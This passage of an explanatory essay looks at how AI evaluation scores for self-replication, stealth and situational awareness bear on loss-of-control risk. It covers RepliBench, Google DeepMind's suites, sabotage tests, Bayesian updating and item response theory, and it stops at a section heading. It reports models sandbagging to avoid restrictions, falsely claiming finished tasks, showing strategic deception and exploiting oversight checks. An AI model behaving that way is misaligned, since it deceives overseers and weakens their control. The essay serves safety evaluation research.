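# Thresholds, plateaus and smooth slopes as evidence about loss-of-control risk

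## What are thresholds, plateaus and slopes evidence of?

AI developers and government institutes test each new generation of AI models for abilities that could help a system escape human control. In a typical test, evaluators give a model a computer, some tools and a task, such as renting a server without human help, and record whether it succeeds. They combine the results from a fixed set of tasks (a suite) into one score, and run the same suite on each new model. Over several generations, the scores may pass a level marked in advance as worrying (a threshold), climb steadily (a smooth slope) or stop changing (a plateau). People draw conclusions about danger from each of these patterns, but how much they can justifiably conclude depends on what the score measures and what they expected it to be.

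### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop or correct them. A chatbot that insults a customer acts against its operator's intentions, but this is not loss of control because the operator can switch it off.

"Loss of control" has no settled definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common, usable one in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries and did not find one. Published definitions differ mostly in how hard it must be to regain control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international expert assessment, described systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European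 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Everyday usage of "loss of control" is looser still. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose remarks appear in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, applies the term to events that have already happened, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI regained control of its machines, so the episode falls well short of what the 2026 Safety Report describes. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* distinguishes three levels of increasing severity: an unauthorised action, a failed attempt to intervene, and a system that nobody can bring back under control.

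Nobody has observed a severe loss of control, so there is no accident rate to consult, as there is for cars. Expert opinion is too divided to substitute for one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others expect that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first. Evaluators therefore test for the abilities that a loss of control could require. The report lists seven: acting autonomously on plans, deception, inferring what people believe and want, situational awareness, evading oversight, persuasion, and autonomous replication. It adds that experts disagree about which combination would be enough, and at what level.

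Self-replication means an AI system setting up working copies of itself on other computers and keeping them running. It is on the list because the last resort against a misbehaving program is to turn off the machine, which fails if copies run on machines the operators cannot find or have no authority over. The UK government's AI Security Institute splits the process into four stages in its RepliBench test suite: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping access. The tasks include passing the identity checks of financial services and renting computers from a cloud provider.

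Stealth is the ability to pursue a hidden aim without overseers noticing. It prevents correction, because overseers have to notice a problem before they can correct it. Stealth also helps a system replicate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that a system replicating in the real world would have to complete several actions in sequence and remain undetected throughout.

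Situational awareness is the ability to work out facts about oneself and one's deployment and to use them. A system with a hidden aim would need it to tell when it is being watched. A model that recognises a test can also behave differently during it, which would make its scores for every other ability less trustworthy. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising test environments and at producing misleading results in them.

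### From a score to a probability of harm

Discussions of test results tend to slide between four quantities. They form a chain, in which each depends on the one before:

score → underlying ability → propensity → probability of harm, given the safeguards

The score is the only one of the four that evaluators observe directly. It is the share of tasks in one suite that a model solved with a given set of tools and computing budget. Evaluators have to infer the underlying ability, which is what the model can do.

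A score can understate or overstate a model's capability. It is too low when evaluators put little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute concedes that it may generally underestimate the ceiling of what models can do. A score is also too low when a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after learning that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. So far, the evidence of sandbagging comes from conditions that researchers arranged. The institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own test runs and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose, though it grants that its monitors could have missed some cases. A score is too high when the tasks are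 easier than their real counterparts, as the institute says of its replication tasks, or when a model exploits a loophole to get credit without completing the task.

Propensity is how likely a model is to do something unprompted. A model cannot do unprompted what it cannot do at all, but its abilities otherwise tell us little about its propensities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats how often and why systems use the abilities that undermine control as a separate research topic, and it classes the replication results published so far as early evidence about component abilities. The UK institute also separates ability from propensity in its summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which says that a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to do so spontaneously.

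Harm then depends on where the system runs and who is monitoring it. A coding agent with a cloud account may be able to create new servers, which a customer-service chatbot cannot do. Monitoring matters as much as permissions, and *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has lagged behind the models' capabilities. The Safety Report's 2025 edition listed two requirements for loss of control, the abilities and their use against human control. The 2026 edition added a third, a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity.

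Written as a product, the chain looks like this:

P(harm) = P(able) × P(attempts it, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it attempts it)

The replication score is evidence about the first factor in the formula, not a factor itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst sets the factors at 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, which makes the risk 0.001, or one in a thousand. A test result that doubles the first factor to 0.4 doubles the risk to two in a thousand. A result that makes the analyst certain of the ability raises the first factor to 1 and the risk to five in a thousand, and no higher replication score can raise the risk further through this factor. For somebody who started out giving the ability a one-in-a-thousand chance, becoming certain would multiply the risk by a thousand. So two people can accept the same test result, reason correctly, and revise their risk estimates by very different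 amounts.

The first and last factors in the formula are not fully separate. A high stealth score bears on both, because a stealthier system is more likely to get past the monitors. The formula also covers only unprompted behaviour. If a person instructed a system to undermine control, the middle factor would concern the person rather than the system.

### The three patterns

A threshold is a level of score or ability, set in advance, that people treat as a discrete event when a model crosses it. A slope is a steady rise in scores across successive model generations. A plateau is a run of generations in which scores hardly change. The invented series below give the percentage of tasks that each of five successive generations solves.

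| Pattern | Five generations | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, set at 50 | 44, 46, 48, 51, 52 | The fourth generation crosses the line |
| Slope | 12, 23, 33, 44, 54 | Each generation gains about ten points |
| Plateau | 61, 63, 62, 62, 63 | Nothing has changed beyond noise |

A plateau can occur at any level. The series 2, 3, 2 and 97, 98, 97 are both plateaus, although they may be flat for quite different reasons. A series can also fit two labels, as the slope in the table does when it passes 50 in its last generation.

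Slopes and plateaus are patterns in the scores, whereas a threshold is a line that someone chose. In the table's first row, the score crosses the threshold with a gain of three points, hardly bigger than the gains on either side of it. The crossing stands out only because someone drew the line at 50 and perhaps attached a consequence to it, such as stricter security. Choosing the line well is hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it remains difficult to assess at what level models would be likely enough to undermine control to warrant mandatory measures, and that abilities may interact in ways nobody yet understands. The same growth in ability can also produce any of the three patterns, depending on how hard the suite's tasks are.

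### How evidence moves an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence justifies. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

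Suppose a householder suspects a leaking pipe and puts the chance at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. She closes every tap overnight and reads the water meter in the morning. The meter will have moved 80% of the time in a house with a leak and 10% of the time in a house without one, for example because a toilet cistern refilled. If it has moved, the likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8, and the odds become 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%. If it has not moved, the ratio is 20/90, and her 10% falls to about 2.4%. The ratio compares the two kinds of house, so if the meter moved every night in both, the ratio would be 1 and the reading would not change her estimate.

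The example also illustrates a constraint on evidence in general. Before she looks, the householder can work out that the meter will have moved with probability 17% (8% from houses with a leak and 9% from houses without). So she faces a 17% chance of rising to 47% and an 83% chance of falling to 2.4%. Weighted by those chances, the two outcomes average exactly 10%, where she started. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and he derives it in a line by splitting the probability of a hypothesis H according to whether the evidence E turns up:

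P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the prior, and the right side is the average of the possible posteriors. The result is much older than its name. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on a statistics blog, cites a 1983 work by Goldstein for it.

A result that an analyst was certain to see cannot change their estimate, and one they were nearly certain to see can raise it only slightly. Suppose an analyst is 95% confident that the next model will score higher than the last, and assigns a 10% probability to the hypothesis that models are on course for a dangerous ability. Even if that hypothesis guaranteed a higher score, seeing one would raise the 10% only to about 10.5%. A flat score would be much more informative, because under the same assumption it would reduce the probability to zero.

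The rule also forbids counting every outcome as evidence for the same conclusion. Yudkowsky's example is Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 attacked the reasoning of the witch trials, which treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt, since witches were supposed to pretend to be virtuous. A reader of AI scores makes the same error by taking a rise as proof that danger is approaching and a flat line as proof that the models are hiding it. It is easier to make the milder error of giving plateaus no weight while treating every rise as a reason for more concern. If a plateau carries no weight, the other possible results, averaged by their probabilities, must carry none either, so not every rise can be a reason for more concern. Readers can legitimately argue that some plateaus are informative and others are not, but they have to make that argument before seeing the result.

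Two contested views depend on likelihood ratios of this kind. One holds that a plateau usually reflects the limit of the test rather than of the model, so a flat score is weak evidence of safety. The other holds that only completing the whole task matters for risk, so progress on its separate steps should hardly change the risk estimate.

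## How have replication and stealth scores moved since 2023?

Scores on self-replication tasks rose steeply between 2023 and 2025. Scores on stealth tasks hardly changed between 2025 and August 2026, although models became much better at situational awareness over the same period. Both records are short. Evaluators also changed the tasks, the number of attempts or the way they ran the models more than once, so some scores can't be joined into a series.

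Most of the tests behind these records consist of component tasks, each covering one necessary step in a harmful course of action. A component task might check whether a model can set up software on a rented server when someone else has supplied the account. An end-to-end test would require the model to complete the whole sequence without help.

### The first replication tasks

Some early results came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied autonomous replication and adaptation. They defined a system as having this ability to the extent that it can, on its own, make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. They left escaping from the developer out of the definition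 so that it would still apply if somebody had leaked or stolen the model's weights.

The researchers built four agents, each made up of a language model and a program, called scaffolding, that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a command or opening a web page. Three used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one used Anthropic's Claude. Each agent tried each of 12 tasks once, for a total of 48 runs, and a person marked every run as complete, partially complete or not complete.

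One of the easier tasks was to find a password in a computer's files. Harder tasks included setting up a language model on a rented server and carrying out a phishing exercise against a student who had agreed to take part. All 12 were meant to be easier than real replication. The researchers were fairly confident that a system able to replicate under messy real-world conditions would solve most or all of them, so failing many would suggest that a system could not replicate. They also chose tasks with different kinds of obstacles, so that gaining a single skill would not let a system suddenly pass many of them.

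The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but failed when they ran into difficulties on complex tasks. In the phishing exercise, one agent took more than a hundred actions but researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the target. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate.

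They were much less confident about what would come next. They did not think the results gave good assurance about a next generation of models, for instance one trained with 100 times the effective compute, unless developers also ran tests during training. They expected that further training of the existing models could produce substantially more competent agents, even if the training wasn't aimed at replication. Their elicitation had been modest, and they warned that their four agents set no upper limit on the risk from the underlying models, since somebody else might build better scaffolding.

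The 2023 scores are cleaner measures of capability than some later ones because human overseers overrode the agents' refusals. GPT-4 and Claude had both been trained to refuse unethical requests, and the agents often refused parts of the tasks. The overseers wanted to measure what the agents could do rather than what they were inclined to do.

### RepliBench

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took a more systematic approach with *RepliBench*, a suite of 20 task families. To choose them, AISI adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from a failure and traces what would have to happen to cause it. AISI put autonomous replication at the top of the tree, split it into its four stages, from getting the weights to keeping access, and kept splitting until it reached abilities small enough to test.

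A task family is a group of related tasks, often at several levels of difficulty. In one family, the model has to get a set of weights off a server, and the tasks differ in how well the server protects them. AISI counts 65 individual tasks in its text and 86 in a figure caption. All of them run in a sealed-off computing environment that simulates outside services, such as payment processors, where possible.

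AISI summarises the results with a measure called pass@10, the chance that a model solves a task at least once in ten attempts. If a model succeeds on any one attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent of each other, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

The term in brackets is the chance of failing once, and its tenth power is the chance of failing ten times in a row. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five has a pass@10 of 89%. To reach 50%, a model needs to succeed on only about 6.7% of its attempts. So a pass@10 above 50% means the model can do the task at least occasionally, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether it does so reliably.

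Whether ten tries is a fair allowance depends on the step. A program filling in a sign-up form can probably try again after a mistake, but one that sets off an alarm while copying protected files may get no further chance. For a task like that, pass@10 overstates how well the model would do in practice.

AISI tested seven leading models, and the best had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest variants. The models did well wherever a task had a well-defined interface, such as a cloud provider's website or a cryptocurrency transaction. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They all struggled with the identity check that a financial service would require, and they had trouble with realistic protections on model weights and with setting up copies that would keep running. AISI expected the identity-check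 scores to improve substantially with later models because image generators had improved since it ran the tests, so progress in a different field can raise a component score.

Models sometimes failed in odd ways, such as claiming to have finished tasks on which they had taken no action. Some noticed that they were in a simulated environment and refused to continue, and others skipped subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. AISI lists these behaviours as possible confounders of its measurements. They also make it harder to separate ability from propensity, as METR's overseers had tried to do, because a model that declines a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. The 2025 RepliBench scores may therefore understate ability somewhat, though nobody has published a figure for how much.

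METR's result ("only the easiest" of 12 tasks) and AISI's (15 families out of 20) can't be compared to show a trend. AISI made the theft of weights one of its four stages, but METR left it out of its definition. AISI's measure also allows ten attempts, while METR gave each agent one. A model with a 6.7% chance of success per attempt would fail METR's single attempt 93% of the time but reach AISI's 50% mark.

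### The replication trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the same tasks on old and new models, which is a better way to measure change over time because the test doesn't change along with the models. Its trends report does this with 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%. AISI has tested models only since November 2023, so it must have tested the early-2023 model after its release. The low starting score also agrees with what METR found at the time using different tasks.

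Scores rose from under 5% to over 60% in roughly two and a half years, an average gain of a little more than 20 percentage points a year. The institute describes the trend as upward and continuing, and "slope" is the right label for it. But its charts trace the best score so far, so the line can never fall, and it leaves out any newer model that did worse than an older one. The report also covers only models released up to October 2025, and the absence of 2026 models is a large gap for a measure that was gaining about 20 points a year.

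Models also improved on the institute's other software tasks as their replication scores rose. On tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025. Much of RepliBench also consists of software and administrative work on computers. The most likely explanation for the rise in replication scores is mostly general improvement at long computer tasks, rather than a special talent for self-copying.

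The average also hides uneven performance across stages. In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models were best at simplified versions of the early stages, getting money and computing power. They struggled with the later ones, installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI's earlier RepliBench results had shown the same pattern. A model that solves 90% of early-stage tasks and 30% of an equal number of late-stage tasks would score 60%, the same as a model that solves 60% of each, but their chances of completing a whole sequence would be quite different. Some researchers therefore prefer tests of the whole sequence.

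### Stealth and situational awareness

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has the longest public record of stealth scores. Phuong and colleagues introduced the company's two test suites in a 2025 paper, one with five challenges for stealth and the other with eleven for situational awareness. The company has used both in its safety reports since.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a stealth challenge called Strategic Rule Breaking. The model handles customer support requests under a set of rules, and its score depends on how many requests it resolves. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. The model must work out how the checks operate and exploit them to get a high score.

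In Max Tokens, one of the situational awareness challenges, the task requires more text than the model's configuration lets it produce at a time. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing it. It doesn't have to deceive an overseer, which is the main difference between the two suites. A model could be very good at finding out facts about its own setup and still be bad at hiding what it does with them.

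In the original runs, no model solved more than two of the five stealth challenges or three of the eleven situational awareness challenges. Four challenges were not solved by any model. The company built a pass rule and a safety case on these counts, but the counts alone show that the models were weak at both abilities.

The next results came in November 2025, when Google DeepMind reported tests of an early version of Gemini 3 Pro that it judged similar enough to the released one. It gave this version and nearly all the older models in the comparison 50 attempts at each challenge. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges. The stealth suite had apparently shrunk. The report mentions five stealth challenges where it discusses threats, but four where it gives methods and results. The change from the earlier two of five to one of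 four does not establish a decline, because dropping a challenge that models could already solve would be enough to produce it.

Scores on individual challenges are more reliable than the counts, and they were mostly flat. Gemini 3 Pro performed much like the Gemini 2.5 models on stealth, except that it did far worse on the Oversight Pattern challenge. Its situational awareness results were also similar, with notable gains on the "read logs" and "approved directories" challenges. In many cases it scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

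With 50 attempts, small differences mean little. If a model succeeds about half the time on a challenge scored as pass or fail, the standard error of its measured rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. For the difference between two such models the standard error is about 10 points, so a gap of anything up to 20 points could easily be chance. "Similar" in these reports is therefore compatible with a modest real change in either direction. It is not compatible with the kind of gain that RepliBench recorded over two and a half years, at least not on a challenge where the scores had room to move.

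Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of twelve hard cybersecurity challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. A general lack of progress therefore doesn't explain why the stealth scores stayed flat.

In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported stealth performance similar to that of Gemini 3 Pro, but gains on some situational awareness challenges. The newer model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently: Max Tokens, "context size mod" and "oversight frequency". Its performance on the remaining challenges was inconsistent.

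The improvement on the three challenges was real, but its size is hard to state, because a model that had not solved a challenge "consistently" might have solved it a third of the time or never. The card also gives no new count out of eleven. Since results on the other challenges were inconsistent, the count could have stayed near three while the set of solved challenges changed. The methods also differed. The February results come from Deep Think, a mode in which the model spends more computation on reasoning before it answers, whereas the November report does not describe its Gemini 3 Pro runs that way. Some of the improvement may be due to the extra reasoning and some to the newer model. The result is still striking because the company also ran the stealth challenges in Deep Think mode, and those results did not change.

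The divergence continued in August. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), that model was similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro on stealth and stronger on situational awareness. It could tell when it was in a test environment, but it could not get around the test's restrictions. Flash is Google's cheaper line and 3.1 Pro was a flagship, so the comparison is not quite one generation against the next, and the similar stealth result may represent some progress for the cheaper line. But it shows no gain in stealth among the best available models.

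Two other cards from 2026 contain no new stealth measurements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, relies on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), published in September, relies on those for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In both cases the company had judged that the new model had no meaningful new capabilities in the areas its safety framework covers. That may well be right, but these cards should not count as two more flat points in the series. The plateau rests on three readings after the original one, in November, February and August. There may already be a fourth, since Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists a card for a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October 2026.

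Google DeepMind also changed the level against which it judges these scores. In November 2025 it used two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model would reach the lower one if its stealth and situational awareness were good enough that, without further safeguards, the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The April 2026 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* replaced the two levels with a single Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the company had previously treated misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as a separate, exploratory area, and that the new version merged it with the risks of automated AI research. No Gemini model tested up to August 2026 reached the level under either arrangement, so the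 record on stealth and situational awareness contains a plateau and a sharp rise but no crossing of a danger level set in advance.

### Sabotage tests

Stealth matters for risk mainly because of what a system could do undetected, and some evaluators test this more directly by checking whether a model can sabotage work it is supposed to help with. Outside evaluators who ran such tests on Gemini 3 Pro found it better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps. Scores on the stealth suite were flat between the same generations. The report gives no sabotage scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown, but the result is a reason not to rely on the stealth suite alone to measure covert ability.

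Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind accepted that this could affect users in rare cases, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model's low scores indicated that it was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Three months later, the next model was much better at situational awareness, so the argument from inability depended more heavily on limited stealth.

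Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argues that the company's Claude models were weak at deception on complex tasks, and it lists three sabotage evaluations. In one, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a hidden side task while a monitor watches its work. The others test whether a model can sabotage research by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and whether it can devise strategies for subverting oversight. The report includes the caveat that Anthropic lacked high confidence in its elicitation of these abilities. If the testers did not bring out a model's full ability, a poor result does less to show that the model lacks it.

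The alignment assessment in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 covers sandbagging, situational awareness and attempts by the models to copy themselves out of the company's control. Much of it examines how the models behave in contrived situations, so it is more informative about propensity than ability. The pilot report's verdict of "weak" is closer to what the Google DeepMind suites measure, but it is a judgement from a single date, so it cannot by itself show a slope or a plateau.

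### The series side by side

The table separates measures that evaluators repeated on successive models from those that provide only a single reading.

| Measure | Dates | Scores | Pattern | Changes in tasks or method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's replication tasks (Kinniment and colleagues) | 2023 | Four agents completed only the easiest of 12 tasks | Single reading | One attempt per task; theft of weights left out |
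| RepliBench, all families (AISI) | 2025 | Best model above 50% pass@10 on 15 of 20 families, and on 9 of 20 in the hardest variants | Single reading | New tasks; ten attempts; theft of weights included |
| RepliBench, 11 of the 20 evaluations (UK AI Security Institute) | Early 2023 to summer 2025 | Under 5% to over 60% | Slope | Same tasks throughout; no models from 2026 |
| Stealth challenges (Google DeepMind) | 2025 to August 2026 | 2 of 5 at best, then 1 of 4, then "similar" twice | Plateau at a low level | Five challenges became four; Deep Think mode in February 2026; a Flash model in August |
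| Situational awareness challenges (Google DeepMind) | 2025 to August 2026 | 3 of 11 at best, then 3 of 11, then almost 100% on three challenges that no earlier model had consistently solved, then stronger again | Flat, then a sharp rise | Model cards of 2026 give comparisons instead of counts; same changes of mode and model line as for stealth |
| Sabotage evaluations (Anthropic) | 2025 | Deception on complex tasks judged weak | Single judgement | Low confidence in elicitation |

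## How can the same progress look like a jump, a slope or a flat line?

A test score depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the tasks, so a steady gain in ability can move the score a lot, a little or hardly at all. Likewise, a pupil who scores 90% on an easy exam may know less than one who scores 60% on a hard exam. *AI Measurement Science* recounts how psychologists developed item response theory to separate ability from test difficulty. AI researchers now apply the theory to language models.

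### From ability to score

The simplest version is the Rasch model, or one-parameter model. It gives the probability that a test-taker solves a task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, both measured on the same scale. The model's chance of success depends only on the gap between the two numbers. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. When ability equals difficulty, exp(0) is 1 and the model succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. The curve is symmetric, so a model one unit below the difficulty succeeds 27% of the time.

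One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every task. If the odds start even, the success rate rises from 50% to 73%. If they start at 55 to 1, it rises from 98.2% to 99.3%, a change hardly anyone would notice.

Researchers estimate models' abilities and tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best explain a table of which models solved which tasks. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated task difficulties this way from the answers of many language models. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) used the Rasch model to compare what language models know about local cultures when questioned in different languages.

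### One rate of progress, four curves

Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit with each generation, from −3 in the first to 3 in the seventh. Evaluators test all seven generations on the same four suites. The table shows the expected scores in per cent.

| Suite | Seven generations | What an observer would call it |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks at difficulty 0 | 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 | A steep climb that levels off |
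| All tasks at difficulty −2 | 27, 50, 73, 88, 95, 98, 99 | A plateau from the fifth generation |
| All tasks at difficulty +3 | 0.2, 0.7, 1.8, 4.7, 12, 27, 50 | Nothing for four generations, then a take-off |
| Equal shares at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 | 21, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 79 | A smooth slope |

The last three generations of models score 95, 98 and 99 on the easy suite and 12, 27 and 50 on the hard suite. Someone who saw only the easy scores would conclude that progress had stopped, but might think it had just begun after seeing only the hard ones.

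The mixed suite's scores rise in a nearly straight line because, as the models finish the tasks at one difficulty, they begin to solve those at the next. Each generation gains between nine and ten points, so here a steady slope in the scores does correspond to steady progress, but only because the suite's designers spread the difficulties evenly. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay that compares a test to an instrument with a limited range, describes the drawback of spreading them. With a fixed number of questions, a suite of uniform difficulty distinguishes models sharply within a narrow band of ability, whereas a varied suite covers a wide band less precisely.

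The loss of precision at the extremes follows from the curve. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, give the standard formula for how much information a task yields about ability. With the Rasch model's equal slopes, it reduces to P × (1 − P), which is largest when P is one half. For a suite of N equally hard tasks, the standard error of the estimated ability is then roughly

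1 / √(N × P × (1 − P))

With 100 tasks, the error is 0.2 units for a model scoring 50% and about 0.71 units for one scoring 98%. In the example, a generation's progress is one unit, so at 98% the error is about 70% as large as the progress the suite is supposed to detect.

A pass mark turns any of the four curves into a jump. If the evaluators publish only whether a model scored at least 45%, the easy suite switches from "fail" to "pass" at the second generation, the mixed suite and the suite at difficulty 0 at the fourth, and the hard suite at the seventh. Ability rose by the same amount in each of the five generations between the first switch and the last.

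The number of attempts allowed per task also changes the shape of the curve. RepliBench counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the evaluators scored the hard suite that way and the attempts were independent, its results would go from 0.2, 0.7, 1.8, 4.7, 12, 27 and 50% to about 2, 6, 17, 38, 72, 96 and 100%. The long flat start would largely disappear, and the scores would level off near 100% at the end.

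### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers argued about much the same problem when language models seemed to acquire skills abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of cases in which performance stayed near chance as models grew, then rose well above it.

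One of their cases shows how easily people can misread a flat line. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and that a different design was worth trying. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design but more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 540 billion compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

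The best-known jump is in arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, cites results for three-digit addition: 1% correct for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The first step roughly doubles the model's size and the second multiplies it by more than 13, so the apparent jump at the end covers a much larger increase in size. On the Rasch scale, ability rises by about 2.2 units in the first step and 3.8 in the second, or 1.9 units per doubling of size in the first and 1.0 in the second. The 1% figure is too imprecise to support much, but the three results are quite compatible with an ability that grew no faster at the end than at the beginning.

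In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most such jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Their argument starts from the finding that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows. The chance p of getting a single token right (a token is a small piece of text, such as a digit) therefore rises smoothly too. If an answer has L tokens and counts only when all of them are right, then, treating the tokens as independent,

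accuracy ≈ p^L

Suppose a model gives five-digit answers and p, its chance of getting each digit right, rises in even steps through 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The chance of getting all five digits right is p⁵, so accuracy rises through 3, 8, 17, 33 and 59%. The average number of wrong digits in the same answers falls in a straight line, through 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The chances multiply in the same way when a task has several steps.

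Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by counting wrong tokens instead of requiring exact matches, the jumps became gradual improvements. Adding test questions also helped show gradual improvement, because small tests often miss low success rates. A model that gets one sum in 200 right will usually score zero on 50 questions. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

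They also examined the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match or multiple choice. When they re-scored multiple-choice tasks for Google's LaMDA models using the probability each model gave the correct option, the jumps disappeared. This re-scoring is better evidence than the 92% figure, which would mean less if most BIG-Bench tests used those two metrics anyway.

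Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They had found that the models' error on the correct answers was already falling at sizes where the scores were flat, and they accepted that exact matching could hide gradual gains. But they considered metrics "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer entirely right.

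Berti and colleagues also object that counting wrong tokens is an odd way to measure arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has made only one token error but is out by 7,000. And they think Schaeffer and colleagues set the bar for a jump too high in part of their analysis, which divides the total gain by the typical gain between neighbouring models and uses a cut-off of 100. A series of 5, 10, 20 and 90% scores only 8.5. Both points seem fair, but neither restores the jumps that disappeared when the answers were re-marked.

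*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the main experimental counter-reply. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same text and plotted test results against training loss, the average error in predicting that text. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. The pattern on the exam questions persisted when they measured the probability of the correct answer, which has no pass mark.

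Scores still had a turning point after the change of metric, but they climbed gradually from there instead of jumping. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains which tests showed this turning point, since a reading test with much the same format as the exams, but easier questions, improved from the start. The hard suite in the worked example also stays flat for a long stretch and then climbs. Du and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against the claim that metrics explain everything, but ability itself need not have jumped.

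### Jumps within a single training run

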